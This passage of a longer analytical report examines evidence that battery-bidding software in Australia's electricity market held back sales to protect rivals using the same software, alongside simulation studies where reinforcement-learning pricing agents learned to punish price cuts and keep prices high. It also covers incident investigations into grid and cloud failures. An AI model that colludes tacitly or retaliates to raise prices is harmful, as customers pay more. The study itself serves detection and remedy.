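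Waiting to sell often makes sense, because energy sold at 5 pm is no longer available at 7 pm. Working out the best bid for every interval is complicated, so owners typically use an autobidder, software that calculates and submits bids within limits the owner sets. Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely override it.

The study covers 52 batteries from April 2025 to February 2026. Eschenbaum used company filings and public statements to identify the software provider for 42 of them. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran about two thirds of the capacity of those 42. Battery bids increasingly affect what customers pay. Batteries set the price in about 22% of intervals in 2025, up from about 1% in 2020, according to pv magazine Australia's *No country for old peakers* (2026).

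### Similar bids and the July 2025 disclosure reform

On 1 July 2025, the operator began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held in the latest interval, and how much each battery had held on the previous trading day. Until then, companies had to infer their rivals' stored energy from market data.

Eschenbaum compared pairs of batteries before and after this reform. The table shows how closely the timing of bid revisions matched within each pair, measured as an average daily correlation.

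| Pair of batteries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same software, different regions | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different software, same region | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different software, different regions | 0.050 | 0.035 |

Batteries with the same software revised their bids at similar times before the reform, and their timing matched more closely after it, especially within a region. Their choice of price bands changed less. The correlation between price bands stayed at about 0.37 for pairs with the same software and region, and fell for all other pairs.

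The timing of battery sales also improved after the reform. Eschenbaum tested alternative bids for energy on a sample of intervals. At least one alternative would have earned the owner over A$1 more in 21.7% of cases before the reform and 8.8% afterwards. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, so software updates or the change of season may explain part of the improvement.

Competitors can submit similar bids without acting together. If two batteries get the same forecast from the same software, their bids will rise together even if the software maximises each owner's profit separately. This can still leave customers worse off. In Eschenbaum's theoretical model, the more capacity one provider runs, the more sharply prices rise when energy is scarce, which is also when customers use the most.

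### A test based on forgone profit

To find out whose profits the software was maximising, Eschenbaum looked for profitable sales that batteries did not make:

1. Estimate how much a battery's stored energy would be worth if kept for later in the day.
2. Take the capacity that the battery offered just above the clearing price, and move 10%, 25% or 50% of it down to the clearing price.
3. Clear the market again with only that change. The program for this step reproduced published prices with a median error of 5 cents per megawatt-hour.
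4. Calculate how the change affects the profit of the battery's owner, and the profits of other owners in the region whose batteries use the same software.

Selling more usually benefits the owner but lowers the price for everyone. Software that maximises only its owner's profit should leave no such gains unclaimed on average. If it also gives a weight λ to the profits of rivals with the same software, the condition becomes

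owner's gain + λ × change in those rivals' profits ≤ 0

At λ = 0 only the owner's profit counts, and at λ = 1 a rival's profit counts equally. The estimate is the value of λ that minimizes the sum of squared violations. λ measures the same thing as the ratio in the SocialJax experiments.

Suppose, in an invented example, that an extra sale would earn the owner $40 but lower the price by $3 per megawatt-hour while rivals with the same software are selling 20 megawatt-hours. Those rivals would together lose $60. Software that served only the owner would make the sale, but software with λ above two thirds would not.

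The test used nearly 50,000 altered bids from 19 batteries, all from the evening peak between 4 pm and 10 pm.

### What the test found

When one provider's software ran between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity on offer near the clearing price, the batteries held back as if rivals' profits mattered nearly as much as their owners'. In that range, the estimate of λ, the weight on rivals' profits, was at least 0.75 and mostly 1 for both Tesla and Fluence. Below 30%, taking rivals' profits into account hardly improved the fit. Above 70%, there were too few cases to test because one owner usually held most of the provider's capacity.

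Eschenbaum interprets the abrupt change at 30% as a real threshold in behaviour, since the sample below it was large enough to reveal an effect of the same size. But one would expect a smaller effect below 30% even if the software never changed its rule. In the example, if the rivals were selling only 5 megawatt-hours, they would lose $15, and software with λ = 1 would still make the $40 sale. The 30% figure may therefore partly reflect when restraint becomes visible.

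To estimate the cost to customers, Eschenbaum took each battery's most profitable alternative bid and calculated how far it would have lowered the regional price. The median reduction was $1.28 per megawatt-hour and the average was $2.70. Multiplying the reductions by regional demand gives a cost of about $5.5 million a year, of which $3.1 million is due to Tesla's software and $2.4 million to Fluence's. The true cost could be higher, because the calculation changes one battery's bid at a time and several batteries holding back together would raise prices further.

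However, *Significant shift* (Vorrath, 2026) covers a report which found that the near tripling of battery capacity, together with more diverse ownership of wind and solar farms, is pushing electricity prices down overall.

In the intervals where the test found restraint, the provider's capacity near the clearing price belonged to an average of 2.2 separate firms. A regulator that measured competition by ownership would count those firms as independent.

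### Could something else explain the restraint?

A battery's operator might have hidden reasons not to sell. pv magazine Australia's *The state of charge* (2026) notes that many batteries operate under tolling agreements and other contracts that shift risk and reward to another company, which can make their behaviour hard to interpret from outside. Eschenbaum calculated the hidden cost per megawatt-hour needed to explain the results as well as λ does, for each of four ranges of the provider's share.

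For Tesla, the hidden cost needed was $16 in one range and $59 in another, and no cost was large enough in the other two. For Fluence, it was $8, $11, $15 and $28. Eschenbaum compares these costs with a benchmark of $11, so the evidence is weaker for Fluence. The benchmark is the most that the estimated value of stored energy changed when Eschenbaum varied the settings of the calculation. A real contract could have a larger effect, so the benchmark is not an upper limit on hidden costs.

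A second check protects better against this problem. Any fall in price reduces revenue for every battery that is selling, so Eschenbaum assembled 500 comparison groups from batteries with different software, matched to the real group by number and capacity. None explained the restraint as well as the group that shared the software. If owners were holding back because their contracts paid more when prices were high, the comparison groups should have explained the restraint equally well.

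The test uses actual prices, while the software had only forecasts, so hindsight could also be a problem. But the effect was strongest for bids revised in the last 15 minutes, when forecasts are accurate, and vanished for bids submitted more than an hour ahead. Eschenbaum also ran the test on batteries with the same owner, whose bids are expected to give full weight to one another's profits, and got an estimate of about 1.

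The test found no restraint in the separate markets for frequency services, but there was little to gain from it. Across all the altered bids in those markets, the effect on rivals with the same software totalled less than $5, compared with $559,000 in the energy market.

The study's main limit is that Eschenbaum observed bids but not code. The software may calculate its clients' profits jointly by design, may have learned to hold back, or may follow common rules that happen to have this effect. The study is therefore good evidence of how these batteries behaved, but weak evidence that a learning algorithm discovered the behaviour. It also excludes six days of sustained extreme prices, so it does not cover the most severe scarcity.

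### Learning agents that do not share software

Separate learning programs can also end up with high prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market, and the programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

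Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) also provide some field evidence, from German petrol stations. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) reports that where two stations competed only with each other, margins rose if both adopted pricing algorithms. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) reports that an earlier version of the petrol study put the average increase across stations at 9%. Margins alone cannot show whether the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts.

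Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tried to separate two possible causes of high prices in their simulated electricity markets. One is tacit collusion, in which companies coordinate without an agreement. The other is market power, in which a company can raise its price because customers have few alternatives. They checked whether the agents punished a deviation, and whether agents with little memory and a low discount factor still did so. They also let the generators take turns switching to whichever bid was best at that moment. In a collusive market, the first generator to switch should gain initially, then earn less than it did before switching as the others respond.

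Two of the three markets that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested were consistent with collusion on all three counts. The third was not consistent with collusion on any of them, and they attribute its high prices to market power.

Trading with a battery is harder to learn, because each decision affects how much energy is left for later. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated a few independent Q-learners that each bought and sold stored energy, using only past prices and their own payoffs. The learners quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. In *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an earlier account of the work, Abada and Lambin note that the programs had no information that competitors existed.

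### Collusion or poor learning?

A program may charge high prices because it has not explored enough to discover that undercutting pays. The earlier account called the results collusive, but the published paper calls them "seemingly collusive" and shows that imperfect exploration could be the cause. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Abada and others that makes a similar criticism of the experiment by Calvano and colleagues.

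If the objection is right, better learning algorithms should produce more competitive prices. Deng and colleagues found that two newer methods, deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimisation, generally settled closer to competitive prices than basic Q-learning did. They also found that prices were less likely to stay high when competitors used different methods. But better algorithms do not reliably prevent collusion, since deep Q-networks also colluded in experiments by Sivachandran and Paleja.

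The dispute is partly about definitions. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes research that uses "algorithmic collusion" for any case in which learning programs push prices above the one-shot Nash equilibrium, which would include cases caused by poor learning. Sivachandran and Paleja use the term only when there is a threat of punishment and a third party, such as customers, is harmed.

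The best way to answer the objection is to intervene and observe how the agents respond. In two of the markets, the generators punished a rival for undercutting and then stopped, which an agent that had merely failed to discover undercutting would have no reason to do.

Sivachandran and Paleja changed how two Q-learners learned in a simulated market. They measured collusion on a scale from 0 for competitive profits to 1 for monopoly profits, and the unmodified agents scored 0.88. The researchers then penalised each agent for acting differently after a rival's price cut than after cooperation, and gave it invented experiences in which cutting its own price went unpunished. Together, these changes lowered the score almost to 0. The penalty alone lowered it only part of the way, so the threat of retaliation probably supported some of the high prices, but the agents may also have kept prices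 high because they explored too little.

Poor learning is a less convincing explanation for the Australian data. Software that was bad at bidding might miss profitable sales, but there is no obvious reason its mistakes would protect rivals that use the same software more than comparable rivals that don't.

Customers pay the same high price whatever the cause, but the cause affects which remedy would work. More exploration could help agents that are stuck, but it would not change software designed to maximise its clients' joint profits. Separating the software would be more promising in that case. Abada and Lambin found that batteries competed more when each small operator had an independent algorithm.

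### Why sellers hold back and Gathering agents attack

Sellers in these markets can face the same kind of dilemma as agents in Gathering. Suppose that two batteries can each sell 50 or 70 megawatt-hours. The price is $100 if both sell 50, and falls by $1 for each extra megawatt-hour. Ignoring the value of unsold energy, one battery's revenue is:

| This battery | Other sells 50 | Other sells 70 |
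|---|---|---|
| Sells 50 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Sells 70 | $5,600 | $4,200 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation means selling less, which benefits the two batteries but harms customers. If customers buy 1,000 megawatt-hours in total, including power from other generators, they pay $100,000 when both batteries hold back and $60,000 when neither does. The two batteries together gain only $1,600 of that $40,000 difference, and most of the rest goes to the other generators.

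Four differences in the rules help to explain why Gathering produces attacks and these markets produce restraint.

First, a bid cannot remove a rival. A battery can take a rival's sales by offering a lower price, but the rival can respond five minutes later. The threat of retaliation can therefore sustain restraint among bidders that value future profits, even when they monitor each other imperfectly. The original Gathering agents could not retaliate like this because they had no memory of earlier attacks.

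Second, all sellers in a region receive the same price, so when one sells less and the price rises, the others earn more on everything they sell. By contrast, an agent in Gathering that leaves an apple gives its rival at most that one apple.

Third, the extra money comes from customers, who cannot act in the game. Gathering has no outside party that both agents could exploit, so when apples are scarce, the easiest way for an agent to get more is to keep its rival away from them.

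Finally, one company's software may bid for several competitors. In the example, if each battery's bidding gave the other's revenue a weight of more than 0.6, selling 50 would be the better choice whatever the other did, without memory or a threat of punishment. In the SocialJax games, sharing rewards usually improved the outcome for everyone in the game. Sharing rewards among sellers can also improve the sellers' outcome, but customers pay more as a result.

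Scarcity increases the stakes in both Gathering and electricity markets, but its effect on restraint in bidding is less clear than its effect on attacks in the game. Eschenbaum tested only the evening peak, when prices are highest, so the study does not show whether batteries hold back less at other times. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulations, prices rose further above the competitive level as demand increased, but only when power lines had limits. Yet the two markets that met the tests for collusion had low demand, while the one that did not meet them had medium demand. Scarcity can therefore raise prices by giving individual generators more market power, without making them more likely to collude.

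## Incident investigations: instability without strategy

Disruption that benefits none of the controllers involved has contributed to some of the largest infrastructure failures of recent years, including a blackout across Spain and Portugal. A model with two controllers shows how such disruption can start.

### Two controllers, one error

Suppose that a controller keeps a server room at its target temperature. At every step it measures the error, meaning the gap between the actual and target temperatures, and corrects a fraction k of it. Engineers call k the gain. The remaining error is

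next error = (1 − k) × error

With k = 1.2 the controller overcorrects slightly, but each error is only a fifth as large as the last, so the room settles. Now suppose that the operator installs a second, identical controller, and neither has any information about the other. Both measure the same error and both correct it:

next error = (1 − 2k) × error

Each error is now 1.4 times the last and in the opposite direction. The table starts with a room that is 1°C too warm.

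| Step | One controller | Two controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −2.74 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 3.84 |

A common reward would not help, because the controllers already have the same target. The ideal gain for a controller working alone is 1, which removes the whole error in one step. If two companies each developed that controller, the pair would swing between too warm and too cold forever.

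A room with n controllers settles only if k is below 2/n. At k = 0.3, the room settles with six controllers, but adding a seventh makes the swings grow.

Delay lowers the limit further, because a controller that works from an old measurement keeps correcting an error after it has gone. The table gives the value k must stay below for the room to settle.

| Age of the measurement | One controller | Two controllers |
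|---|---|---|
| Current | 2 | 1 |
| One step | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two steps | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Three steps | 0.45 | 0.22 |

Two controllers with k = 0.6 settle if their measurements are current. If the measurements are one step old, the swings grow by about 10% per step.

Solar inverters that respond only to their own voltage reading have a similar limit. *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2015) predicts that instability is more likely on large networks. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) adds that inverters near the end of long rural lines need the gentlest settings, so using one setting everywhere is risky. In cloud computing, delayed feedback can make controllers swing between running too many virtual machines and too few, according to *Intelligent Autonomous Orchestration for Distributed Cloud Resources using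 Complex-Stability Analysis* (2026).

### Failures that outlast their trigger

The two controllers with k = 1.2 are unstable after any disturbance, however small, so a short test would reveal the problem. Other combinations work well until a large enough shock hits them. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to components that each stabilise themselves in a way that destabilises the others.

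Their main example is a server that can answer 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. If a request gets no answer, the sender retries every four steps, so twenty overdue requests generate five retries per step and use up all the server's spare capacity. The server recovers from a short surge in demand, but after a longer one, retries keep it overloaded even when demand has returned to 30.

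It is sensible for a sender to retry and for the server to answer every message. Farahbakhsh and colleagues find that the failure disappears if senders wait longer after each failed attempt, or if the server answers new requests before retries, neither of which changes the objectives of the senders or the server.

### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the official investigation, *Expert Panel Final Report*, in March 2026. The report calls the outage the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

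Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Power lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded.

The trouble began with two oscillations. The first, at 0.63 hertz, lasted from 12:03 to 12:08. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes it to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. The second, at 0.2 hertz, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22 and was a known pattern in which Iberian generators swing against those in eastern Europe.

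Operators responded by reconnecting power lines and reducing exports to France. Damping, the rate at which a swing dies away, rose from near zero to about 6% for the first oscillation and 4% for the second, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). But the same actions reduced the load on Spain's lines, which raised the voltage.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored, is more critical of the operators. It says they treated the symptoms, since oscillations kept returning that morning, and counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage. ENTSO-E considers the damping measures successful. Both assessments agree that the voltage responded to the damping measures.

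The collapse itself took less than 90 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are disconnected |

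Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. When the plants cut their output by 500 MW, they also absorbed less reactive power. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, put the reduction at about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). The generation near Granada was absorbing another 165 MVAr when it disconnected. Each loss of absorption raised the voltage further, which caused more plants to disconnect.

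### How protection spread the failure

Albustami and Taha describe the disconnections by protection systems as positive feedback, because each one pushed the next plant closer to its limit. Voltage control should have counteracted this, but much of it was too weak or too slow.

The safety margin was also small. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, compared with 420 in Portugal, and some generators were required to stay connected only up to that same 435. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some plants had stricter settings than the rules allowed, and that some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

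The main grid near Granada was at only 417.9 kilovolts just before the first large disconnection. Relays may measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, so a shield that checked only the main grid could have missed the danger. Albustami and Taha propose a tool that predicts the voltage at each relay instead. In their simulations, no plant that the tool classified as safe disconnected within the relay's time window.

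Operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some of these while the voltage was low during the oscillations and had to reconnect them by hand, which created the same problem of delay as in the two-controller example. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

Even the emergency plan was poorly suited to the failure. The loss of generation lowered the frequency, and automatic equipment disconnected customers to restore the balance. Bialek points out that this again reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage.

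Small generators added a disturbance that operators could not observe. Demand on local grids appeared to rise by about 317 MW in the final minute, partly because rooftop solar systems disconnected and the homes they had supplied drew power from the grid. pv magazine reports that local network operators had no actual output data for generators below 1 MW. Investigators had to rely partly on figures that two inverter manufacturers volunteered.

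### Data centres in Virginia

Protection on the customer's side can cause a similar problem. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line, leading to the six faults used earlier to illustrate protection speeds. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that automatic equipment at each end kept trying to reconnect the damaged line, and every attempt made the voltage dip again, for a total of six dips within 82 seconds.

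The data centres' own controls moved about 1,500 MW of load from the grid to backup power. The utility's equipment disconnected none of it. Many of the controls counted voltage dips, and a typical setting moved the whole site to backup after three dips within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand.

About 1,260 MW dropped off the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to how the line's reconnection attempts interacted with these counters.

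NERC's timings show that the two schemes only narrowly clashed. The pause between the second and third dips was about 15 seconds. If it had lasted just over a minute and the later attempts had kept their spacing, no minute would have contained three dips, so the typical counter would never have operated.

The grid withstood that event, although voltage rose to 7% above normal and operators had to lower it. A larger event on 22 July 2026 came closer to a cascade. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that 2,970 MW of data-centre load in Virginia disconnected after a single fault. Voltage then rose, and another 1,099 MW disconnected in response. Enforceable rules on how large a disturbance data centres must tolerate are not expected until 2027.

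Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at AWS, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Each setting protected its building, but nobody had coordinated them with the utility's equipment. Companies also reused designs across sites, so many sites reacted at once. So identical controllers can be a hazard even if they have no means of coordinating with each other.

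### The AWS outage of October 2025

The third case involves a single owner and no power equipment. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure that began on 19 October 2025 in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs look up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses.

One AWS program, the Planner, regularly produced new plans for the directory entries. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied those plans independently, so that the system would keep working if one copy failed. The outage developed in five steps:

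1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally applied its old plan over the new one. Its check was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come into force.
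5. The database's main entry was left empty, and no Enactor could apply another plan until engineers repaired the system.

This failure was a race condition rather than an oscillation, meaning that the result depended on which process finished first. But delay was again part of the cause, and each program was doing a useful job.

After engineers restored the directory, a second failure followed. The program that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew its connection with each of them. There were so many servers that renewals expired before they were complete, which added more renewals to the queue. This resembles the retry example. Engineers ended it by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines that ran the program.

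A third failure did involve oscillation. New virtual servers came into service before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks alternated between failing and passing, and traffic distributors kept removing working capacity and putting it back. The extra load slowed the checks, so the system removed even more. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a single distributor can remove, which is much like lowering k.

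### Four questions for an investigator

An investigator who finds one controller harming another can ask four questions to tell instability from strategic conflict. None is decisive alone.

1. Does the behaviour pay the controller that shows it, and does the gain come from the other's loss? Two controllers that overcorrect a temperature both do worse. A depot that over-requests beside a restrained neighbour receives more power because the neighbour receives less.
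2. Does it persist with frozen policies? Instability does, because it comes from the settings. A learned attack can persist too, so the more useful comparison is what happens when learning resumes. Oscillation lowers both controllers' rewards, which gives them a reason to change, whereas nightly retraining moved the depots towards over-requesting.
3. Does lowering the gain or the delay end it? This usually cures instability, but a weaker controller is also a weaker attacker. The investigator should therefore check whether either controller would profit by returning to its old setting. With k = 0.5 each, the two temperature controllers remove the error at once and neither would. Stopping an oscillation may also leave a separate problem of unequal shares, as it did with BBR and CUBIC.
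4. Does it depend on who the other party is? An investigator can replace the neighbour with a simple device that has the same physical effect. Instability should continue. Behaviour that changes with the neighbour's owner or software points to strategy, as in the Australian battery data, though indiscriminate over-requesting would pass unnoticed.

The table applies the questions to the main failure in each incident.

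| Question | Iberian disconnections | Virginia data centres | AWS directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from another's loss? | No, disconnected plants stopped selling | No, though switching protected the site | No, one owner bore the loss |
| Persists with frozen policies? | Yes, relays had fixed settings | Yes, counters had fixed settings | Yes, the flaw was in the program |
| Would different settings or timing end it? | Probably, with more reactive power in reserve | Probably, with a longer pause | Probably, with a check at each update |
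| Depends on who the other party is? | No, relays responded to voltage | No, counters responded to dips | No, any delayed Enactor could do it |

The answers in the third row are partly inferences. For Iberia, they are based on the panel's simulations, in which larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Greater inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the European grid.

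The Virginia case shows why the first question has two parts. According to Savalia, switching to batteries costs a data centre nothing, while losing a rack of servers is very expensive. The owner therefore benefits from leaving the grid early. But the benefit would be the same if no one else used the grid, so the owner has no reason to cause the disturbance, though also too little reason to prevent it. If so many sites left that they endangered the supply they all need, this could become a social dilemma without any aggression.

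One part of the Iberian case looks more strategic than the disconnections. Several large conventional generators met their reactive power target less than 75% of the time, and Spanish rules imposed no economic penalty for falling short. Where voltage support costs money or wears out equipment, a company could save by leaving it to others. The owner would make that decision, just as the owner would choose a more aggressive controller for the depot.

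There is little evidence for such a motive. Power Magazine reports that some of the generators seemed to be using the manufacturer's default settings, which suggests neglect. In April 2026, Spain's competition regulator opened proceedings against the grid operator and power companies over alleged breaches. The proceedings may reveal more about the companies' reasons.

### What investigators look for

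None of these investigations reports a controller attacking a rival for gain. This is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because the investigators were looking for physical and technical causes. ENTSO-E's panel explicitly left liability to the national authorities, EPRI did not investigate wrongdoing, and AWS wrote the account of its own outage.

Missing records make hidden motives harder to rule out. In Spain, several plant owners told the panel that they had no fault records to explain why their equipment had disconnected. Another 208 MW of small wind and solar generation quickly reduced its output or disconnected for unknown reasons. Faulty settings are the most likely explanation, given how many the panel found elsewhere, but nobody can apply the four questions to a plant that has no data.

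The incidents were also unlikely to reveal learned aggression, because the accounts describe relays, counters, manual switching and conventional programs, none of which learned from its effect on a neighbour. To detect a learned attack, an investigator would need a record of voltages or requests, as well as each controller's reward, update history and owner's income. Grid operators do not routinely collect the last three.
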